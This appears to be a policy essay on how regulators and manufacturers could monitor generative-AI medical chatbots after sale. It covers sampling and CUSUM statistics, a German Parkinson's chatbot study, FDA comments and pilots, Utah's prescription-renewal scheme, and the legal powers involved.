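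Drift monitoring tracks figures that a computer can collect from every conversation, such as users' ages and languages, the topics they raise and the advice they receive. It can be very sensitive. If a chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day and normally tells 2% of users to call an ambulance, about 400 people a day get that advice. A fall to 300 is five standard deviations below normal, so the manufacturer would see it within a day without asking a doctor to grade anything. But a doctor would still have to read some of the conversations to find out why the rate fell, because the chatbot may have started missing emergencies, or a flu outbreak may have brought in many people with mild symptoms.

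The fourth option is to have a second model read every conversation and flag the ones that look dangerous. Innolitics quotes the FDA's term for such models, "machine-based supervisory agents". A second model could find rare errors that a random sample would miss, if it recognises them.

### A monitored chatbot in Germany

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination of software and doctors on jAImes, a free chatbot run by a German patient foundation that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. The chatbot looks up answers in 221 selected documents, and its instructions forbid it to diagnose, set doses or change treatment. The researchers analysed all 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days in public use, between November 2025 and March 2026.

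A model separate from the chatbot rated 88.6% of the conversations as good, 11.0% as partly adequate and 0.4% as inadequate. It flagged 212 for human review, and negative user feedback added 12 more. One researcher read these 224 conversations and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures.

Three of the five involved users who wrote about suicide. In one, a person recently diagnosed with Parkinson's expressed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts. The supervising model ran only after the 129 days had ended, so nobody read the conversation in time to help. The developer then strengthened the crisis instructions, and the chatbot responded correctly when the team repeated the conversation.

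The neurologists read a random 100 of the conversations that the supervising model had rated as good and found critical errors in four. The chatbot had recommended an unsuitable drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, suggested a drug that is not a first choice for tremor, misstated how long a form of levodopa works, and confused one medicine with another. At a rate of 4%, the 1,803 conversations rated as good would together contain about 72 critical errors, with a plausible range from 29 to 177, compared with five in the flagged conversations.

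The supervising model was therefore useful for finding suicidal users but poor at finding wrong drug information. This makes sense, because a mention of suicide is easy to recognise, while a confident sentence about the wrong drug looks much like one about the right drug. A manufacturer that relied on the model alone would have reported that 0.4% of conversations were inadequate. The model's monthly ratings also stayed stable throughout, so a chart of them would not have revealed the problem.

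The study has some weaknesses. The developer and the foundation's president co-wrote it, although neurologists with no ties to either made the final judgements. The two neurologists read different halves of the sample, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. A stronger supervising model might also have missed fewer errors. Repeating the check on a random sample would test this, and regulators should require such a check of any manufacturer that uses software to supervise its device. The foundation did all this voluntarily, because an outside legal assessment had concluded that jAImes was neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system.

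### How quickly a monthly sample detects a change

Suppose clinicians review 200 randomly chosen answers from the triage chatbot each month. Normally 2% of answers contain an error, so they find four on average. The manufacturer investigates if they find nine or more. If the error rate doubles to 4%, they will find eight on average, still one short of the number that triggers an investigation.

The alarm threshold of nine is still above the new average, so the alarm sounds in only 41% of months. The manufacturer takes about two and a half months on average to detect the doubling, and there is a 21% chance that it will not have noticed after three. With 600,000 conversations a month and one answer in each, the doubling adds 12,000 wrong answers every month. When the error rate has not changed, the alarm sounds by chance in 2% of months, or about once every four years.

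Lowering the threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Reviewing more answers can speed up detection and reduce false alarms. With 800 answers and an alarm at 25 errors, the manufacturer would detect the doubling in 92% of months, with about the same rate of false alarms. At three minutes an answer, reviewing 800 answers would take one clinician 40 hours a month, compared with 10 hours for 200.

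A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart makes better use of a small sample by combining each month's errors with those from earlier months. Each month, the manufacturer adds the number of errors to a running score and subtracts six, which is halfway between the normal average of four and the average of eight after a doubling. If the score falls below zero, the manufacturer resets it to zero. In normal months the score stays near zero, but after a doubling it tends to rise by two a month.

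If a tool makes 7, 8 and 7 errors in three consecutive months, the simple alarm is not triggered because no month reaches nine. The CUSUM score rises from 1 to 3 to 4 over the same period, so a manufacturer that investigates at a score of 4 would act in the third month.

| Method | Average time to detect a doubling | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, alarm at 9 errors | 2.5 months | 4 years |
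| 400 answers, alarm at 15 errors | 1.6 months | 5 years |
| 800 answers, alarm at 25 errors | 1.1 months | 4 years |
| 200 answers, CUSUM alarm at a score of 4 | 2.6 months | 7 years |
| 200 answers, CUSUM alarm at a score of 5 | 3.1 months | 16 years |

The CUSUM does not detect a doubling much faster, but it greatly reduces false alarms at no extra cost. Fewer false alarms matter to a manufacturer that keeps separate charts for different languages, topics and hospitals. Ten independent charts that each give a false alarm in 2% of months would together produce at least one in 18% of months. The manufacturer has to review more answers to detect a doubling quickly.

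Suppose 10% of users write in Spanish, and the error rate in Spanish rises from 2% to 20% while the rate for other users stays at 2%. The overall rate rises only to 3.8%, so the Spanish rate is worth charting separately. But a monthly sample of 200 conversations would include only about 20 in Spanish, too few to chart. The manufacturer should therefore oversample Spanish conversations and weight the results when estimating the overall rate.

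Emergencies also need extra sampling, as in bench tests. If one user in 50 has an emergency, a monthly sample of 200 conversations contains only about four. If an update raised the share of missed emergencies from 1% to 5%, reviewers would see one missed emergency every five months on average. The manufacturer could instead use software to pick out conversations that mention danger signs, regardless of the chatbot's advice, until clinicians have 300 real emergencies to grade each month. The same update would then raise the number of missed emergencies from about three a month to fifteen, which reviewers would easily notice.

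The charts are also reliable only if reviewers grade consistently. A stricter new reviewer can make a stable device look worse, and a tired reviewer can hide a real decline. The manufacturer can tell whether the device or the grading has changed by mixing in some conversations that the team has already graded.

### Who should do the monitoring

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices, including generative ones, in actual use, as Crowell & Moring reported. It received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised, and the main groups disagreed about who should do the measuring.

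Manufacturers opposed a new monitoring system. AdvaMed, the largest American device industry group, argued that existing quality rules provide strong mechanisms for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a second group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which listed the relevant clauses of ISO 13485 on feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. The association also said that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale.

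AdvaMed is right that a manufacturer can run a good monitoring programme within its quality system, and duplicate paperwork would help nobody. But the clauses do not require a manufacturer to read any conversations, so a company could collect complaints carefully, receive almost none and conclude that its chatbot is safe. The argument about locked models is weaker still, because a tool's answers can become wrong even if its manufacturer changes nothing.

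Hospitals wanted vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI tools after release. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association argued that vendors must answer for the tools they sell, since hospitals often cannot see how an AI system reaches its conclusions. It added that many rural and other small hospitals lack the staff for monitoring, and some have not adopted AI tools for this reason. It asked the FDA to set standards for vendors, with performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons also thought that vendors should do the monitoring.

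The hospitals' position also makes statistical sense, because only the manufacturer can combine the data from all its customers. But the same letter asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision support from monitoring standards. Many language model tools for doctors fall into that category, so small hospitals would have to monitor on their own the tools that no regulator has reviewed.

Patients asked for more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that when a device goes wrong, patients face extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. These burdens rarely appear in standard measures, but they could be useful early signs of error because they are far more common than deaths.

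The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, would limit surveillance to devices that raise objective concerns. That saves money, but concerns about a language model usually emerge from the monitoring itself, because plausible mistakes go unnoticed unless someone reads a sample of conversations.

The best argument for mandatory monitoring is that voluntary monitoring puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. A manufacturer that reads its tool's conversations will find errors, which it may then have to report, fix and explain in court. A competitor that doesn't check will have fewer errors on record. A common minimum would remove the advantage of not checking. Regulators could require every manufacturer of a tool that advises on individual patients to keep records of its answers, have clinicians grade a random sample of a stated size and report the results in a standard form. Riskier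 tools could require larger samples, and manufacturers could do all of this within their existing quality systems, as AdvaMed prefers.

Hospitals would still need to help, since they know what happened to the patient. The EU's AI Act will similarly require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the instructions and inform the provider about risks. A small hospital can reasonably report outcomes and suspected errors, even if it cannot calculate error rates.

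The FDA's power to impose a general duty is less clear. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal authority to carry out its ideas for monitoring after sale, and may have to update its quality rules. The FDA has also asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies, according to Arnold & Porter.

### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Clinicians can review only stored conversations, which may contain facts that patients have not told their families. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats health information as a special category that companies may use only on particular grounds. One of these grounds is ensuring the quality and safety of medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it. A manufacturer with surveillance duties under the MDR therefore has a good argument for reviewing conversations, but it must still collect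 no more data than it needs.

In the United States, the privacy rules that apply to a tool depend on who runs it. Federal health privacy rules let a hospital use patient records to assess and improve its own quality of care, and a vendor can do this for the hospital under contract. These rules often do not cover an app that a patient downloads, so her protection depends largely on the company's privacy policy and state law.

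Duke University's health system, for example, logs the use of Scout, its tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record with links to the sources. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that every user accepts an agreement stating that the hospital will log usage for safety monitoring, among other purposes. A security review found that the hospital needed a way to verify the logs independently, so the developers began sending all questions and answers to a protected store. Scout handled 80,465 tasks in 11 months, more than enough for regular sampling. The study measured how much clinicians used the tool but did not measure its error rate.

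Anonymity protects users but limits monitoring. The operators of jAImes stored no names or contact details, so they could not reach the suicidal user even after they found the conversation. They reconsidered this design and kept it, because people may be more willing to mention stigmatised problems to an anonymous service. They also could not tell whether two conversations came from the same person, which makes their error rates less certain.

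Letting users refuse review would respect their wishes but could distort the sample. If people who discuss suicide, abortion or drug use refuse more often, reviewers will see fewer of the conversations in which a mistake could do the most harm. A manufacturer can give users less reason to refuse by removing names and places before anyone reads a conversation, limiting access to a few clinicians and deleting the text after grading. It should also record how many users refuse and, as far as it can without reading their conversations, which topics they raised.

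A better design for a triage chatbot would let users leave a phone number for follow-up. A nurse could call a random sample of them a few days later and ask what they did and what the doctor found. Those who agree will not be typical of all users, but their answers would give the manufacturer the diagnosis, which it cannot get from transcripts.

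## Accepting less proof before sale in return for monitoring

A regulator could ask a manufacturer to prove less before sale if the manufacturer will monitor its device closely afterwards. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty regarding a GenAI-enabled device's benefit-risk profile" by relying more on monitoring after sale (quoted by Innolitics, which links the sentence to Question 18). According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering this only for some devices, and would combine the monitoring with re-evaluation and change controls. Covington (2026) reads this as a sign that the agency may be open to moving some of its checks from before sale to afterwards.

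A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty about the benefit side of a tool's benefit-risk profile than about the risk side. If nobody knows whether a tool helps, patients may waste their time on it, but some may die if nobody knows whether it misses heart attacks.

### What use can reveal

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA reasons that no test before sale is likely to capture the full behaviour of a device whose answers vary and whose model may change. Innolitics goes further, arguing that monitoring controls the same risk better than premarket studies do, because it catches failures that nobody predicted and continues after the review ends. It also argues that accepting less premarket proof in return for monitoring would save manufacturers money and give the FDA more evidence.

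Calculations partly support accepting less proof before sale in return for monitoring. If the triage chatbot gives fatal advice in one conversation in 10,000, a bench test with 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of missing the fault. Once the chatbot holds 600,000 conversations a month, the fault will appear about 60 times a month. Monitoring can also reveal small differences between groups of patients. A study needs about 21,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.4%. Few companies could afford a study that large before sale, but a popular tool could reach that many patients in weeks.

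However, using a tool produces evidence only if someone looks for it. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations a month would come across that fatal advice about once every four years. To detect the rise in treatment failures, the manufacturer would need to know patients' outcomes and compare them with those of similar patients treated without the tool. A complaints inbox and a monthly accuracy score would reveal neither problem.

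Innolitics' objection that a premarket study tests one frozen version also applies to monitoring. If a manufacturer changes its model every three months, most of a year's monitoring data will come from versions that patients no longer use. Monitoring also raises an ethical concern, because people in a trial have usually agreed to take part and have researchers watching over them, whereas the first users of a lightly tested product may not know that they are providing the evidence.

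### Conditions for a fair trade

Four conditions have to hold before monitoring can replace evidence from before sale.

Monitoring can replace some of the proof required before sale only if it can detect the harm. The supervising model in the German Parkinson's study found users who wrote about suicide but missed most of the wrong drug information, so accepting less proof would be safer for suicide risk than for wrong drug information.

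The manufacturer must be able to tell whether the tool caused the harm. It can do so by releasing the tool to hospitals in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. This adds little work if the manufacturer was going to release the tool gradually anyway, but it requires more patients than a study that randomises individuals, because hospitals differ from one another.

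Regulators should accept less proof before sale only if the harm is reversible, as it usually is after a week of poor dietary advice but often is not after a missed emergency. A company can turn off software in minutes, unlike a hip implant, but that does not help a patient who has already had a stroke at home.

Finally, the manufacturer must find the fault before it reaches many patients. If the chatbot's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, reviewers with a monthly sample of 200 answers take about two and a half months to notice. By then, the chatbot has given about 30,000 extra wrong answers. If only 5% of users had access, there would be about 1,500. Reviewers would notice the problem just as quickly, because the speed of detection depends on how many answers they read. A cap on users therefore reduces harm with almost no loss of evidence, as long as enough conversations remain to fill the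 sample.

An app that coaches people with prediabetes could meet all four conditions. The triage chatbot could meet the first and last with effort, but its worst mistakes are irreversible and hard to trace to the chatbot without following up with patients. Its manufacturer should still have to show before sale that it rarely misses emergencies and that ordinary users understand its advice. The FDA could wait until after release for evidence on whether the chatbot reduces unnecessary hospital visits.

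### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already testing a version of this trade in its TEMPO pilot. The pilot is connected to ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, and it rewards measurable improvements in health. The first organisations began taking part in July 2026.

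Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while its device is part of ACCESS care. These can include authorisation before sale and the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. The agency decides for each device which requirements it won't enforce. The manufacturer still needs authorisation to offer the device for the same use outside ACCESS.

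Only certain devices are eligible. They must treat outpatients under a clinician's supervision and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. They must also aim to improve outcomes in one of four areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic problems, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, including diabetes
- chronic muscle and joint pain
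- depression or anxiety

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area, all based in the United States, partly so that it can inspect them and their records. A device has to be close to ready for use.

In return, the manufacturer must provide data. The FDA suggests that applicants supply evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly benefit patients, along with a plan for collecting and analysing data from use. It also suggests that they set performance goals for patient outcomes and submit interim reports, perhaps every six months, on injuries and new risks. The manufacturer must also propose a date for a normal application, because the agency expects participants eventually to use the data they have collected to seek authorisation.

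According to the FDA, the first participant was Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors. Its Glucose Health Program helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and gives patients tailored guidance. The FDA mentions "AI insights" but does not say whether a generative model produces them, so Dexcom's selection is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a language model in the pilot.

TEMPO meets several of the conditions for a fair trade, because it excludes the most dangerous devices, keeps a clinician involved and requires a later application. The exclusion will be hardest to apply in mental health. Some users of a chatbot for people with depression will probably be suicidal, so it is difficult to argue that the product has no potential for serious risk.

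The pilot is weaker at showing whether a device caused an improvement, because the FDA asks for performance goals but does not list a comparison group. People often join a programme after an unusually bad reading, and their next reading tends to be better even without treatment. Suppose a population's true systolic blood pressure averages 130, with a standard deviation of 12, and the error in a single cuff reading has a standard deviation of 8. If a programme enrols everyone with a reading of 140 or more, their average reading will fall from about 148 to 143 without treatment, which a manufacturer could report as a five-point improvement. Medicare could avoid this problem by comparing participants with similar patients whose organisations do not use the device.

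Regulators should also be more cautious about waiving consent and ethics review than about waiving an application. A patient who receives an unauthorised device should at least know that its manufacturer is still collecting the evidence.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah made a bolder trade in January 2026, when it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software asks patients about their health and renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Utah has an office that can relax state rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. The Doctronic scheme excludes painkillers that people may misuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the software.

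Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one first.

Doctronic told the state that its software had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That means it disagreed in four cases, but with a sample of this size, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 2%. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription. The software might choose a good drug for a sore throat and still fail to notice that a patient's kidney function has become too poor for a pill she has taken for years.

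The 250 reviews are more relevant, but they cannot rule out rare mistakes. If doctors find no unsafe renewals among them, the true rate is probably below 1.2%. A fault that affects one renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the 250. If the software later handles 100,000 renewals a year in that class, the fault will affect about 200 of them. A class can also include several drugs with different risks, so doctors may have seen only a few renewals for the most dangerous one.

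A doctor who approves 200 sensible renewals in a row may also barely read the next 50. The state could mix in some renewals that should be refused and count how many the doctors catch. It could also require more reviews for more dangerous drugs, perhaps 3,000 for a drug whose misuse can kill and fewer for an antihistamine. The software's refusals matter too, because a patient who cannot renew her blood pressure pills may stop taking them.

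Utah can decide who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law. If the software makes the clinical decision, it is probably a device, and the FDA could require evidence for it regardless of what the state has agreed to.

### The record of earlier bargains

Regulators have accepted promises of later evidence before, with mixed results. In a 2015 study in *JAMA*, Rathi and colleagues looked at high-risk treatment devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011. Three to five years after approval, manufacturers had completed only about 13% of the postmarket studies they had started. Some of those studies needed long follow-up, so they were not necessarily late, but doctors were choosing implants during those years without their results.

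The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported better results the same year. It found that most studies the FDA had required as a condition of approval were making adequate progress. The record was worse for studies the FDA had ordered under section 522 of the device statute. About 88% of the 392 orders since 2008 were inactive, often because the FDA had merged studies or the manufacturer had stopped selling the product.

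In January 2012, after reports of pain and other injuries, the FDA ordered manufacturers of surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse to study the product. Most of them stopped selling it instead. In April 2019, the agency told the last two to stop as well, because they still had not shown that the mesh was safe and effective. Patients could therefore receive it for seven years after the FDA had asked for the evidence.

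A language model tool should be easier to study than an implant, because its conversations are already stored and many outcomes appear within weeks. But as with an implant, once the product is on sale, its manufacturer gains little from finishing a study that might end the sales. For drugs that receive accelerated approval on early evidence, Congress addressed this problem in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The equivalent for a clinical chatbot would be to require a working monitoring system before the first sale, with reviewers hired and the first sample graded.

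In Lenz's experience, the FDA has also seldom been willing to make such trades for devices. She points out that its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows it to authorise a device while questions about effectiveness remain, if postmarket data can answer them. She wonders whether a change of approach for generative AI would spread to other types of device.

A closer precedent is the Software Precertification pilot, which the FDA began with nine companies in 2017. Companies with a good record of building software would have faced a lighter review before sale and would have reported on how their products performed in use. In 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach under its existing powers.

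### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Regulators could also arrange this trade by treating the software like a new doctor. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three papers for its comparison with physicians. Patel and Blumenthal wrote one in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a licensure framework in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues write about AI agents in healthcare in *Nature Medicine* (2025).

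Lenz lists the parts of medical regulation that the FDA has borrowed: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Digital Health Insights adds a defined scope of practice. For the triage chatbot, this could mean an exam with hidden cases, followed by a period in which nurses check its advice before patients see it. The chatbot could then advise only on minor complaints at first and take on more serious ones as its results came in. The manufacturer would have to have the chatbot retake the exam at fixed intervals and publish its record.

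Letting software gain independence in steps, and lose it again, has an advantage over a single decision to authorise a product. Utah's scheme already works somewhat like this. But a model's mistakes are repeated in every copy, whereas doctors err separately.

Imagine 1,000 doctors who each see 1,000 patients with a certain symptom. Each doctor has an independent 1% chance of holding a dangerous false belief about that symptom. About ten doctors will hold the belief, and about 10,000 of the million patients will get bad advice. If one model with the same 1% chance replaces all the doctors, the expected number of patients who get bad advice is still 10,000. But there is a 99% chance that none of them get it and a 1% chance that all one million do.

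Medical licensing relies on mistakes varying between doctors, so that a colleague can notice when one doctor's patients do worse than everyone else's. When one model serves a whole country, there may be no better-performing alternative to compare it with. Suspending a model is also harder than suspending a doctor. A medical board can suspend one doctor while the rest keep working, but suspending a popular model may leave thousands of clinics without a tool they depend on.

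Shared behaviour also has benefits. Once someone finds an error, the manufacturer can correct it in every copy of the model within a day, whereas a medical board would have to find each doctor who makes the same error. A model also handles enough patients to expose rare faults quickly. These benefits depend on releasing it slowly. New doctors see a few thousand patients over years of supervision, but a model could see that many in a morning. A software licence should therefore limit the number of patients at each stage as well as the time.

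The licence would have to cover a single version of the model and lapse when the manufacturer replaces that version, unless the new one passes the same exam. The penalties also have to fall on the manufacturer, because the threat of losing a career can't deter software.

### What the comments say

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as widely varied. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

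The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and hospitals, accepts in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that evidence and postmarket controls should grow with risk. But it warns against rules under which a small difference in how the FDA describes a device would bring a much heavier burden. Companies would then design products to stay just below the line. Accepting less proof before sale in return for monitoring carries the same danger. If only "lower-risk" products qualified for lighter review, manufacturers would have good reason to describe their products that way.

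The Chamber also dislikes the idea of "competency" because a general label could suggest human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks instead, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber is right about this, and the same concern counts against licensing, because a patient who hears that a chatbot is "licensed" may assume that it has a doctor's judgement on subjects that nobody tested.

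In its letter, the Chamber asks the FDA to explain when shadow deployment would be enough to support a review. For software that reads records, this might be better than early sale because it puts no patient at risk. The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier simply because patients use them. It argues that the FDA should look at what happens between the tool's answer and the medical decision. That is sensible for an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment. But when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest, no one else checks that advice before the patient decides what to do.

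Innolitics urges companies that answer only one of the 26 questions to answer the one on accepting less proof before sale in return for monitoring. This trade would let manufacturers earn revenue while they gather evidence. That is a legitimate aim, but manufacturers would earn the revenue even if they never produced the evidence.

Vaidya reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its delegates also adopted a policy that medical practice must remain under physicians' oversight, and asked the association to study the licensing of autonomous AI. Doctors have an economic interest in this, since licensed software could compete with them. But if a manufacturer proves less about a tool before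 sale, the doctors who supervise the tool will have to catch more of its mistakes, usually without extra pay or time.

A year earlier, the device industry had opposed new monitoring duties for everyone, MedTech Dive reported. If the FDA accepted both that argument and the case for lighter premarket review, it would give up evidence before sale without getting more monitoring in return. Any rule that reduces the evidence required before sale therefore has to require the monitoring as well.

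Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is generally more sceptical of evidence from use. In comments on the fees that device companies pay the FDA, it called relying on such evidence instead of randomised trials "often a fool's errand". It was referring to sources such as electronic billing records. Stored conversations are much better than billing records for judging what a chatbot told its users, but no better for judging whether patients recovered more often. Public Citizen is right to demand a comparison group for that second question.

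### Which steps may need new legal powers

The FDA leaves open whether its ideas fit its existing authority. The answer depends on the step.

| Step | Existing American power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Require monitoring of a Class III device | Conditions attached to premarket approval | Few language model tools are likely to be in Class III |
| Require monitoring of a new type of Class II device | Special controls in a De Novo decision | Does not reach devices cleared under older types |
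| Order a study of a device already on sale | Section 522 | Covers only some devices, and usually for no more than 36 months |
| Accept less evidence of effectiveness before sale | The statute tells the FDA to consider this in premarket approval | Does not mention evidence of safety |
| Waive requirements in a pilot | Enforcement discretion | The legal duties remain, and a later administration could enforce them |
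| Grant a clearance that expires without new data | No clear power for 510(k) devices | Probably needs legislation |
| License software to practise medicine | States license clinicians | The FDA has no such role |

Congress has accepted part of this trade since 1997 by requiring the FDA to consider, in premarket approval, whether postmarket controls can reduce the effectiveness data it needs. This fits the view that uncertainty about benefit is easier to accept than uncertainty about harm. But most AI devices use the 510(k) route, where this provision does not apply.

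Section 522 is also slow for software. A manufacturer has up to 15 months after an order to begin the study, and by then it may have replaced its model more than once.

States decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. A chatbot that diagnoses and prescribes is a device doing a doctor's work, so its manufacturer could need fifty state licences on top of federal review, or could find a state that requires very little. Legal experts have questioned the FDA's authority over such devices and warned of confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

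The hardest step may be withdrawing a product when its manufacturer fails to deliver the promised monitoring. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell*, a case about a knee implant, that the FDA could not simply revoke a 510(k) clearance it had decided was a mistake, and had to use the slower procedure for changing a device's class. The agency can still act against a device that proves dangerous, but missing data are not enough to show danger. Without new legislation, the De Novo route is the safer choice for a lightly tested product, because the FDA could make monitoring and regular reporting of results a special control. A manufacturer that stopped meeting that requirement would no longer have an authorised device.
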